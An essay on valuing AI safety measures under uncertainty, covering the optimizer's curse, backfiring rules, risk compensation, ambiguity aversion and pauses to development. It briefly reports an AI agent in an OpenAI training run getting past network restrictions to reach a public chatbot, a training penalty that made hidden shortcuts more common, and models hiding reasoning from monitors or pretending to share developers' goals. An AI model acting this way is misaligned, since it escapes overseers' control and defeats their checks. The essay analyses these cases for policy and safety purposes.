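A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that a choice may be sound even when its estimated value is too high. That is less likely if some estimates are much rougher than others. If 15 of the 30 estimates had errors four times as large as the rest, the highest would almost always be one of those 15, and the funder would be choosing projects mainly because their estimates were uncertain.

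### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's solution is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution for how well such measures work, based on what the funder believed before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average:

corrected effect = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0.02 percentage points and s = 0.02, and a measure's estimated effect is 0.10 points with e = 0.04. Then w is 0.2, and the corrected effect is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036 points. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the maximum acceptable cost of the measure falls 64%, from $10 billion to $3.6 billion.

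The correction can also change which measure looks best. A project with an estimated effect of only 0.06 points but an error of 0.01 has a corrected effect of 0.052, so it is the better choice at the same price.

Shulman and Thornley also assume an effect of 0.10 points, and their package needs 0.062 to break even. The same correction would therefore put the package below break-even. But they chose 0.10 as a deliberately low figure, so it is less likely to be too high by chance.

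The charity evaluator GiveWell applied this formula to extravagant claims in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), using an analysis by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a claimed effect X is as large as X, the corrected effect is X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so under these assumptions someone attempting Pascal's mugging gains nothing by promising more.

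### The prior is also a guess

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, objects that funders rarely have the data to construct a prior. Few charitable programmes have had their effects measured rigorously, and many causes are new. Expressing a hunch as a probability distribution may then only make it look scientific. The analyst would rather check whether a project looks good under several different models, and ask experts who think about the problem in different ways.

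GiveWell had already conceded that priors are hard to justify. Its example was the website BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers after adding ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and GiveWell believed that an earlier change to the number had dramatically altered the rankings. GiveWell still argued against leaving the prior out. This is a good reply, because taking an estimate at face value amounts to using a prior with unlimited spread, under which an enormous effect is as plausible as a small one.

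The funder can also check how much the prior matters. For the estimate of 0.10 points, with the prior mean still at 0.02:

| Standard deviation of the prior (points) | Weight on the estimate | Corrected effect (points) | Maximum acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.025 | $2.5 billion |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.036 | $3.6 billion |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.060 | $6.0 billion |
| 0.08 | 80% | 0.084 | $8.4 billion |

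A measure that costs $2 billion is worth buying under all four priors, so the decision doesn't depend on which prior is right. At $5 billion, it is worth buying only if the standard deviation is above about 0.03.

Companies that run many experiments can estimate a prior from their own results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for experiments at Meta, and *SAGE* (2026) does it for changes to the instructions given to an AI system. In *SAGE*, the average change improved results by 1.02%, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.88%, but the typical measurement error was 3.05%. With those figures w is about 0.28, so a change that appeared to improve results by 5% probably improved them by about 2%. An AI developer could correct the test scores of its classifiers in this way, but not its estimates of how much they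 change the probability of a catastrophe.

Anyone making the correction should also check whether the expert has already made it. If an expert's estimate of 0.036 points already allows for past disappointments, applying the formula would correct it twice and reduce it to 0.023.

### When a measure might raise the risk

Some safety measures could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a measure lowers the risk by g if it works and raises it by h if it backfires, and the chance of backfiring is q. Its expected effect is

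(1 − q) × g − q × h

A hypothetical rule that slows down the most careful AI developers costs $2 billion. It lowers the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points if their competitors slow down too, but raises it by 0.15 points if a less careful developer takes the lead. If the rule could not backfire, it would be worth $5 billion. With a 20% chance of backfiring, the expected reduction in risk is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01 points, which is worth only $1 billion, so the rule is not worth its cost even though it is four times as likely to help as to harm. With a 25% chance, the expected reduction is zero, and the rule would not be worth having even if it were free.

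A measure can also do harm by making a catastrophe worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and does more damage the more powerful it has become, a safeguard that only postpones the first failure makes things worse. Cappelen et al. doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safeguards depend on fallible people and near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction.

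The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. A safeguard that halves the probability of a catastrophe lowers the expected loss unless it also at least doubles the damage. Cappelen and colleagues still give funders a good reason to ask whether a measure prevents a failure or only delays it.

### Side effects of research and rules

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer, a side effect that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls a capabilities externality. Making models more truthful, for example, can improve their general abilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that when safety benchmarks closely track capability, developers can present more capable models as safer. A funder who rewards higher scores on those benchmarks may be paying for the capability gains it worries about.

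Success can also make people less careful. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on understanding and controlling what happens inside AI models, acknowledges that its methods might make people worry less about AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and so lead companies or countries to race harder. Sempere, who uses AI safety research as his benchmark, is unsure whether the AI safety community has done more good than harm. Neither work measures the size of the effect. In Google's training accident, a penalty measurably backfired and made hidden shortcuts more common, though on a much smaller scale.

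Rules can backfire by changing who does the safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. In a simple version, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units, for a total of 1, and makes a profit of 0.75.

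Suppose a regulator requires the adapter to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.9. The builder can stop investing in safety, because the adapter has to make up the difference. The builder's profit rises to 0.9, the adapter's falls to 0.09, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9. If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the builder and 1.2 from the finished product, safety rises to 1.2 and each company makes a profit of 0.84. Each company benefits from the other's spending on safety, so both gain from a rule that makes both spend more.

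A rule that slows the leading developer could also change how its competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants often chose a faster but unsafe way to develop AI, even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. Players in a game have little to lose, so this is weak evidence about how much risk real developers would take.

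*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race between two states. It finds that a state that has fallen behind cuts corners if it is close to the leader and highly hostile to it, and that letting this state catch up lowers the shared risk. If the states are less hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker state holds back until it catches up, so slowing the leader could make a disaster more likely. Whether a rule that slows the leader helps may therefore depend on how close and how hostile the second-place state is.

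### Safer systems and riskier use

People may respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests, for example, that training AI models on human ratings of their answers, which makes them more reliable, may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

The same post gives a simple model. A developer chooses how capable a system to release, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer's payoff is C + k if there is no catastrophe and zero if there is one, where k is the value of life without AI. The best choice is C = S − k, or no release at all if S is below k. With k = 1:

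| Safety work | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

At first, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer releases a system that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If there is a limit to how much capability is useful, further safety work eventually lowers the risk again. Aviation followed this pattern. If planes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would have flown, so hardly anyone would have died in crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer.

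The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from cars. Engineering studies had implied that US road deaths would be 20% higher without legally required safety devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses and other offsetting effects had cancelled virtually all of this benefit. His data over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars while causing more pedestrian deaths, but his comparison across states did not show this pattern.

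Later research disputes how general the effect is. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced US traffic deaths, though by considerably less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. The evidence for risk compensation is apparently much stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Racing drivers, like AI developers, are rewarded for getting ahead, so they may be a better comparison than ordinary motorists.

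If users offset a share f of a measure's benefit, its effectiveness is multiplied by 1 − f. Peltzman's result implies that f is close to 1, while Cohen and Einav's is consistent with f = 0. An AI safeguard that would lower risk by 0.05 percentage points if nobody changed their behaviour could therefore lower it by anywhere from 0 to 0.05 points, or raise it if f exceeds 1.

### The danger of too much scepticism

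Sceptical corrections penalise measures with little evidence most, and evidence may be scarce only because the harm is new. Suppose two measures would each lower risk by 0.10 points, and both estimates happen to be exactly right. The estimate for the measure against a familiar harm has a standard error of 0.01, and the estimate for the measure against a new harm has a standard error of 0.04. With the earlier prior, the corrected effects are 0.084 and 0.036, so a funder would pay less than half as much for the measure against the new harm.

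That is reasonable if the prior suits both measures. But people have already taken the cheapest precautions against familiar harms, so a prior based on those harms could be too pessimistic about measures against a new one.

The bell curve can also be too pessimistic, since it makes exceptionally effective measures almost impossible. Suppose instead that 16 out of 17 measures lower the risk by 0.015 points and the other lowers it by 0.10. This prior still has a mean and standard deviation of 0.02. But an estimate of 0.10 is now corrected to 0.047 points instead of 0.036, and an estimate of 0.15 to 0.091 instead of 0.046. A funder who expects a few projects to do most of the good should therefore discount high estimates less.

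Corrections can also lead people to miss good options in ordinary experiments. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several methods in simulations and found none that was best for every purpose. Some corrections add so much statistical noise that a company can no longer tell whether a new option beats its current one, and may drop a real improvement. Uncorrected estimates worked well for choosing the best option, as opposed to predicting how well it will do. But those simulations compared options measured with equal precision, which funders of AI safety rarely have.

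For cheap measures, correcting the estimate often doesn't change the decision. A $100 million project against a $10 trillion catastrophe has to lower the risk by only 0.001 percentage points to justify its cost, so cutting an estimated reduction of 0.10 points by 64% would not be a reason to reject it. However, a substantial chance that the project raises the risk could be a reason to reject it.

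## When uncertainty changes what a measure is worth

Correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers the estimate of a measure's effect, but the effect remains uncertain. A funder may expect a measure to lower the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and still think it could do nothing, or twice as much. Many people would pay less for this measure than for one that is certain to lower the risk by 0.1 points. Under expected utility, paying less is a mistake if the measure makes the catastrophe less likely, but it can be right if the measure makes the catastrophe less severe.

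### Lowering the probability of harm

Li and Peter (2018), in *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, ask how much people should pay for a precaution when they don't know how well it works. Suppose that a person with wealth w may lose L with probability p. The most they would pay for a precaution that lowers the probability to p₀ is the sum v that solves

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × u(w − L) = (1 − p₀) × u(w − v) + p₀ × u(w − L − v)

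If the new probability is uncertain, the right-hand side becomes an average over that probability's possible values. The two utilities are the same for every value, so only the average probability matters. Li and Peter therefore find that uncertainty about the effect does not change willingness to pay, as long as the average effect stays the same.

At $10 million per life, a measure certain to cut the risk of death from 1.0% to 0.9% for each of a million people is worth $10 billion. Another measure has an even chance of cutting the risk to 0.8% or leaving it at 1.0%. Each person's chance of dying is then 0.5 × 0.8% + 0.5 × 1.0%, which is also 0.9%. The maximum acceptable cost is therefore $10 billion for this measure too. If the good outcome were 0.7%, the average risk would fall to 0.85% and the maximum acceptable cost would rise to $15 billion.

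This result also applies when the range is wide. Suppose an analyst knows only that a measure for the same million people removes between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points of risk. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about 0.05 points and the maximum worth spending is about $5 billion. If the logarithm of the effect is uniformly distributed, so that the effect is as likely to be between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, the average is about 0.021 points and the maximum is about $2.1 billion. The analyst still has to choose between these distributions, but should not then lower the maximum because the range is wide.

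### Limiting the damage

Some measures reduce the damage instead, such as a plan for shutting down a harmful AI system quickly or a stockpile of medical supplies. Li and Peter find that uncertainty about the effect of these measures lowers willingness to pay for them.

Suppose that a household has $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing $80,000. One precaution is sure to halve the loss. Another has an even chance of preventing the loss completely or not reducing it at all. Each lowers the expected loss by $400. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, the most the household would pay for the reliable precaution solves

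0.99 × ln(100,000 − v) + 0.01 × ln(60,000 − v) = 0.99 × ln(100,000) + 0.01 × ln(20,000)

which gives $1,085. For the unreliable one, the same calculation gives $786, or 28% less. Both amounts exceed $400 because money is worth more to the household after a loss. The unreliable precaution is worth less because it sometimes leaves the household with under $20,000, when another dollar would matter most.

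Only proportions matter with this utility function, so the result also applies to a country with a 1% chance of losing 80% of its income. The country would give up 1.09% of its income for the reliable measure and 0.79% for the unreliable one.

If a government values every life saved equally, a plan that is sure to halve a death toll of one million is worth the same as a plan with an even chance of saving everyone or no one, because both save 500,000 lives in expectation. But some regulators treat large accidents as worse than their death toll alone implies. If harm grows with the square of the death toll, as in the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents, the reliable plan removes 75% of the expected harm and the unreliable one removes 50%, so the unreliable plan is worth a third less.

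### How much to spend when the effect is uncertain

Willingness to pay determines whether a measure of a given size is worth buying. When people can also choose how much to spend on limiting the damage, uncertainty can raise or lower the best amount.

In one of Li and Peter's numerical examples, a person with wealth of 10 has a 10% chance of a loss that shrinks as they put more effort into limiting it. The best amount of effort is 7.19 units if its effect is certain, but 7.83 if the loss will almost always be either close to zero or close to twice its average. This uncertainty leaves the person worse off at any given level of effort, and they would pay less for the precaution as a whole. But they want more protection against the larger loss, a motive economists call prudence, and each extra unit of effort also reduces that loss by more. Tomini (2025), in *Self-protection and self-insurance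 in an age of anxiety*, likewise finds that a prudent person limits damage more when they face an added risk that averages zero.

In another of Li and Peter's examples, the effort may fail, so working harder achieves little in the cases where the loss is largest. More uncertainty then lowers the best amount of effort from 3.83 units to 3.45. Before spending more because it knows less, a government therefore needs to check whether the extra spending would help in the bad cases.

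*Reliability of Risk Management* (Briys, Schlesinger and von der Schulenburg, 1991) examines protection that can fail, such as a sprinkler that does not work or an insurer that goes bankrupt. When protection is fully reliable, more risk-averse people buy more insurance and do more to limit their losses. The paper shows that this need not hold when protection is unreliable, and that insurance and efforts to limit damage may then no longer be substitutes.

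Paying for unreliable protection makes the worst outcome worse. Suppose a household has $100,000, would lose $80,000 of it in a fire, and can buy a sprinkler for $10,000. If there is a fire and the sprinkler fails, the household has $10,000 left instead of $20,000. Someone who cares only about the worst outcome would refuse to buy the sprinkler, although a less cautious person might find it well worth the price. The effect is small when the precaution, like a classifier, costs little compared with what people would have left after the disaster.

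Uncertainty about how much spending lowers the probability of harm doesn't change the best amount to spend if the average effect stays the same at every level of spending. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each $10 billion of research removes half of the remaining risk, so $20 billion removes 75%. If the share removed is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and is the same for each $10 billion, the first $10 billion still removes 50% on average, but $20 billion removes only 59%. The second $10 billion is then less valuable, because it removes an average of 9% of the original risk instead of 25%.

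It can also be misleading to calculate the best amount for each possible case and then take the average. The government that could buy research in blocks of $10 billion, with benefits that started at $48 billion and halved each time, should spend $30 billion if the research works. If it doesn't work, the best amount is zero. A government that has to decide before finding out should multiply the benefits by the chance of success and stop when the next $10 billion would bring less than it costs:

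| Chance that the research works | Average of the best amounts | Best amount to spend before knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 80% | $24 billion | $20 billion |
| 50% | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $6 billion | Nothing |

Jones's figure of 8.1% of national income is an average of the best spending levels from his simulations, each calculated as if the true inputs were known. This average can be too high or too low for someone who doesn't know the inputs. That person should first average the risk that would remain at each level of spending, and then choose the best level.

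### When effectiveness depends on the risk

People often estimate a measure's expected effect by multiplying the average risk by the average share of it that the measure removes. This is correct only if the two are uncorrelated. In general,

expected reduction = average risk × average share removed + covariance of the two

where the covariance is negative if the measure tends to work worse when the risk is higher.

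Suppose AI is equally likely to pose a 1.8% or a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, and a measure would remove 10% of the higher risk or 90% of the lower one. The measure removes 0.18 percentage points in both cases, so the expected reduction is 0.18 points. Multiplying the average risk (1%) by the average share removed (50%) would overstate the reduction as 0.5 points. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the maximum acceptable cost of the measure is $18 billion instead of $50 billion. If the measure removed 90% of the higher risk and 10% of the lower one, the expected reduction would be 0.82 points and the maximum would be $82 billion.

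Strictly speaking, this does not contradict Li and Peter's result, because the mistake is in the average effect itself. But the mistake can be large, and for AI there are reasons to expect a negative correlation. A monitor might catch nearly everything a weak model does wrong but miss much of what a more capable and dangerous model does, especially if that model can hide its reasoning. The correlation could be positive for a rule against releasing any model that fails a safety test. Such a rule would remove little risk if models are safe anyway, but might remove much of it if they are dangerous and the tests detect the danger.

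The severity of the harm can also be correlated with the measure's effect. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of AI disasters by 0.1 percentage points and the average disaster would cost $10 trillion. If the measure prevents only disasters that would cost $1 trillion, it is worth $1 billion, not $10 billion. A funder can avoid these mistakes by asking each expert to describe several scenarios and estimate the probability of harm in each, with and without the measure.

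### Two models of ambiguity aversion

Expected utility theory treats an uncertain probability as if it were known to equal its average, but many people do not. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) gives the example of two lotteries for the same prize. The probability of winning is exactly 1/2 in the first, and equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4 in the second. The overall chance of winning is the same, but someone averse to ambiguity prefers the first lottery. Daniel Ellsberg made this kind of preference famous in 1961.

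In the smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, a decision-maker first works out the expected utility U(θ) for each possible set of probabilities θ. They then combine the results as

value = φ⁻¹(average of φ(U(θ)))

If φ is a straight line, the model is the same as ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out at higher values, bad possibilities lower the total by more than equally likely good ones raise it. The worst-case model, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, goes further and uses only the probability distribution that gives the lowest expected utility.

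Both models can either raise or lower the maximum acceptable cost. For an illustration, suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A 0.2% risk is then an expected loss of $20 billion, and a 1.8% risk is one of $180 billion. One version of the smooth model replaces the possible losses x, in billions of dollars, with the single loss

100 × ln(average of e^(x/100))

For equal chances of $20 billion and $180 billion, the ordinary average is $100 billion, the worst case is $180 billion, and this figure is $129 billion. The maximum cost of a measure is the amount by which it lowers this figure.

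| Risk without the measure | What the measure does | Maximum cost, expected utility | Maximum cost, smooth model | Maximum cost, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lowers the risk to 0.8% or has no effect, with equal chance | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | $0 |
| 0.2% or 1.8% | Removes all of the risk | $100 billion | $129 billion | $180 billion |
| 0.2% or 1.8% | Halves the risk | $50 billion | $71 billion | $90 billion |
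| 0.2% or 1.8% | Removes 0.1 points in either case | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.2% or 1.8% | Removes 0.1 points only if the risk is 0.2% | $5 billion | $1.6 billion | $0 |

In these examples, ambiguity aversion raises the maximum cost when a measure brings the possible expected losses closer together, and lowers it when the measure moves them further apart. It therefore favours measures that help most if AI turns out to be very dangerous. It also makes a measure less attractive if nobody knows whether it works, even when it can't do harm.

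### Conditions for paying more or less

The table treats every dollar as equally valuable. The published models also account for money becoming more valuable as people become poorer, which changes some of the results.

Alary and colleagues show that an ambiguity-averse person always pays more than an ambiguity-neutral person to eliminate an uncertain risk, since this also removes the ambiguity. Such a person also pays more to reduce the size of a loss whose probability is uncertain, as long as that loss leaves them worse off than the other possible outcomes do. But they usually pay less for a precaution that lowers the probability by the same amount in every case, because they act as if the loss were more likely, and the loss would leave them in greater need of the money spent on it. This last result holds if the loss is sufficiently bad and people become less averse to risk as they grow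 richer.

Arthur Snow reached the opposite conclusion in 2011, that ambiguity aversion leads people to put more effort into lowering the probability of a loss. Alary and colleagues explain that the two findings are compatible because Snow assumed that effort lowers every possible probability by the same percentage. A measure that halves the risk takes 0.9 percentage points off a 1.8% risk but only 0.1 off a 0.2% risk, so it also reduces the ambiguity.

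The timing of payment also matters. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, models people who pay now to lower the probability of a loss later. The reason for paying less disappears because the money no longer comes out of what they will have when the loss strikes. If the precaution lowers every possible probability by the same amount, ambiguity aversion raises willingness to pay when that aversion weakens as people become better off, has no effect when it stays constant, and lowers willingness to pay when it grows. This model fits AI safety research better than one in which payment and loss happen together, because funders pay for the research years before the danger they hope to prevent.

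Deaths differ from financial losses because money is usually less useful to people after they die. Treich (2010), in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion*, shows that when this is so, ambiguity aversion raises the value of a statistical life, much as a higher background risk of death does. But his numerical example suggests that the increase is too small to justify the large extra amounts that environmental policy seems to add for ambiguity.

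If money is worth nothing to the dead, the background risk p affects this value only through the factor 1/(1 − p). Treating an average risk of 1% as 1.8% therefore raises the value by only 0.8%, or about $80,000 at $10 million per life.

More ambiguity can lower the value placed on a life. *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey, 2018) compares two situations in which the risk of death is uncertain. In the first, the risk is equally likely to be 20 percentage points above or below its average. In the second, the chance of being 20 points above is the same, but the lower possibilities are spread more widely. The second situation gives a higher value per life when ambiguity aversion is weak, but a lower one when it is strong enough. An official who adds a percentage to the value of a life for greater uncertainty could therefore adjust it in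 the wrong direction.

For climate change, the main influence seems to be how much a policy narrows expert disagreement. In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni combine the smooth model with experts' estimates of the probability of a climate catastrophe. The experts disagree more about a hotter world, so cutting emissions reduces their disagreement as well as the average probability. Berger and colleagues find that this is a much stronger reason for extra cuts than the exact form of people's attitude to ambiguity, and that the extra cuts are substantial. An AI policy that kept developers to systems they understand well might also reduce both, while one that relied on an untested method of control might increase the disagreement.

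### How people respond to ambiguity

*An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity on the Valuation* (Di Mauro and Maffioletti, 1996) reports a 1994 experiment in which 82 students at the University of York each received £10 and were told that they might lose it all. The students bid in auctions to remove this risk, some by reducing the probability of the loss to zero and others by reducing its size to zero, which has the same effect. Each student bid once at each known probability of loss (3%, 20%, 50% and 80%) and once at an uncertain version of each with the same average, such as a range of 1% to 5% instead of 3%.

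At a known 3% risk, the expected loss was 30p, and the median bids were 34p for removing the loss and 51p for removing the probability. Students tended to bid more when a 3% risk was uncertain, but ambiguity had only a weak effect overall, and most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. An otherwise risk-neutral person following the worst-case rule would have bid 50p for the range of 1% to 5%. Only 2 of the 82 students clearly followed that rule. The bids of 17 students fitted expected utility, and those of another 27 fitted a psychological theory in which people adjust an initial estimate upwards when a loss is unlikely and downwards when it is likely.

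The stakes in the experiment were small. Every precaution was sure to work, so the experiment tested how people react to an uncertain danger but didn't test how they react to an uncertain remedy. With AI safety measures, both the danger and the effectiveness of the remedy are uncertain.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found a stronger effect. When the probability of a loss was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance, and the rest would pay more. But multiplying the ambiguous probability by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay, and worry mattered much more than their own estimate of the probability. These answers may be a good guide to how much insurance people will buy, but they are a poor basis for a government threshold, because the threshold would be almost the same for two risks whose probabilities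 differed by a factor of 1,000.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Spread can also matter when there is no limit to how bad the harm could be. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about climate change could make the expected value of an extra dollar in the future infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. It requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and a fat tail, meaning the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls too slowly to offset that rise.

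Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1 in 100,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. If each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much, these cases add 0.1, 1 and 10 to the dollar's expected value. Each further case adds ten times as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. If each step down were instead 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the cases would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for a total of about 0.11.

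Weitzman showed that a fat tail can come from ignorance alone. If someone believes that outcomes follow a bell curve but has to estimate its width from limited data, averaging over the possible widths makes extreme outcomes far more probable than if the width were known. If his theorem applied to AI, a measure that made the very worst outcomes slightly less likely could be worth almost any price, and a funder would learn very little from its average effect.

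William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough relative to how strongly people dislike large losses. The second set of probabilities in the example has too thin a tail for the theorem to apply. Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable. If its value has an upper limit, willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

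Weitzman accepted that some limit exists and connected it to the value of a statistical life, but he worried that the answer would depend heavily on where an analyst puts the limit. The example supports his concern. The three cases add up to 11.1 if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of its present level, but a fourth case raises the total to 111.1 if it can fall to a ten-thousandth.

The theorem doesn't apply to calculations like those of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley, because they give each death a finite value and leave out future generations. An analyst who counted an unlimited number of future people would face a similar problem. A measure that might backfire could also have a fat tail of harms, and its net value would then be an infinite expected benefit minus an infinite expected harm, which is undefined. Weitzman's argument is a strong reason to examine the worst outcomes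 carefully, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending on every measure that might prevent them.

### Should a government be averse to ambiguity?

Berger and colleagues think a government can reasonably share people's dislike of ambiguity, although that dislike alone doesn't settle whether it should. The traditional approach averages the experts' probabilities and treats the average as well established, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Berger and colleagues see nothing irrational in departing from that approach when nobody can say which expert is right. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) similarly write that policy analyses often give uncertainty too little weight.

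In *Optimal prevention of unknown risks*, Gollier (2002) defends expected utility and objects to the worst-case rule. The rule is extremely pessimistic, and analysts can rarely exclude some terrible possibility. During the mad cow crisis, consumers following it would have stopped eating beef altogether, but most did not. Gollier also saw no sensible way for someone following the rule to update their beliefs on new evidence. The evidence on preferences is also mixed, since in a study of 266 business owners facing climate risks, some avoided ambiguity and others sought it.

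These objections are strongest against the worst-case rule. The smooth model takes the better possibilities into account, and a 2009 version by its inventors covers decisions over time. Gollier also shows that a government can have a reason for extra caution even if it isn't averse to ambiguity. In his model, people face the same kind of danger repeatedly and learn from each loss how likely the next one is. Uncertainty then raises the best amount of early prevention under common assumptions about people's attitude to risk. That argument could apply to AI-assisted cyberattacks, which happen often enough to learn from, but not to human extinction, because no one would survive to learn from it.

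Ambiguity aversion does harm when a government makes many separate decisions. Suppose it can choose, 100 times, between a programme that saves 1,000 lives and an equally expensive one that saves either 600 or 1,600. If the errors are independent and both outcomes are equally likely, always choosing the second programme will save about 10,000 more people in total. A government that always chose the first because the evidence for it was better would save fewer people and gain very little protection against a bad overall result. Caution is easier to justify when one mistake affects every programme, as it would if all the experts had misunderstood how AI systems behave, because the errors would not cancel out.

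The worst-case rule also gives no value to a research project that might achieve nothing, however large its possible benefit, so a government that followed the rule would fund hardly any new safety research. The rule makes more sense for deciding whether a developer has met a risk limit, because pessimism about safety research then means demanding more protection rather than buying less. For example, a regulator might want a guarantee that holds even at the lowest plausible productivity of safety research.

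Expected utility is the better starting point for setting a maximum cost, and a government that dislikes ambiguity can show separately how much that changes the answer. In the smooth model above, uncertainty about whether a measure works lowered its maximum cost by only 5%, from $10 billion to $9.5 billion, though a stronger aversion to ambiguity would lower it further. But ignoring the link between effectiveness and the size of the risk raised the maximum cost from $18 billion to $50 billion, a much larger error that both sides of the dispute would want to correct.

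## Paying in computing power and delay

The main burden of some AI safety measures is computing power and delay rather than money. OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI systems adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1%. A developer with no spare chips has to divert chips from serving customers or from research, and loses whatever they would otherwise have produced.

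It is harder to put a monetary value on delay than on computing power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, but he still argues that developers should slow down.

### Proposals to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself, but rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

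AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, with example numbers:

| Option | Example | What slows down or shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to customers | Research on stronger models, and safety research too |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research | Research on stronger models |
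| Older models for research | Developers may use only models at least nine months old to help build new ones | The help that AI gives to research |
| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors | Whatever the company must change to meet the limit |

A company could easily label ordinary research as safety research to meet the minimum share. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, so that a company using this research to build stronger models would also help its competitors. It suggests starting with a 5% minimum and raising it if the arrangement works.

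The group considers the limit on risk the best option in principle but the hardest to run well. Such a limit would slow progress when models become dangerous, whereas fixed shares of computing power mostly slow it while models are still fairly weak. The group has also called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

IFP, a US think tank, proposes that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, companies should move resources into spreading the use of existing AI or making research safer. Customers would then get more use out of today's models while slower research delayed better ones.

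### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has already delayed work for the sake of safety. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in a training run got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but most of the work stopped for less than 11 days because the wider halt began after the first one.

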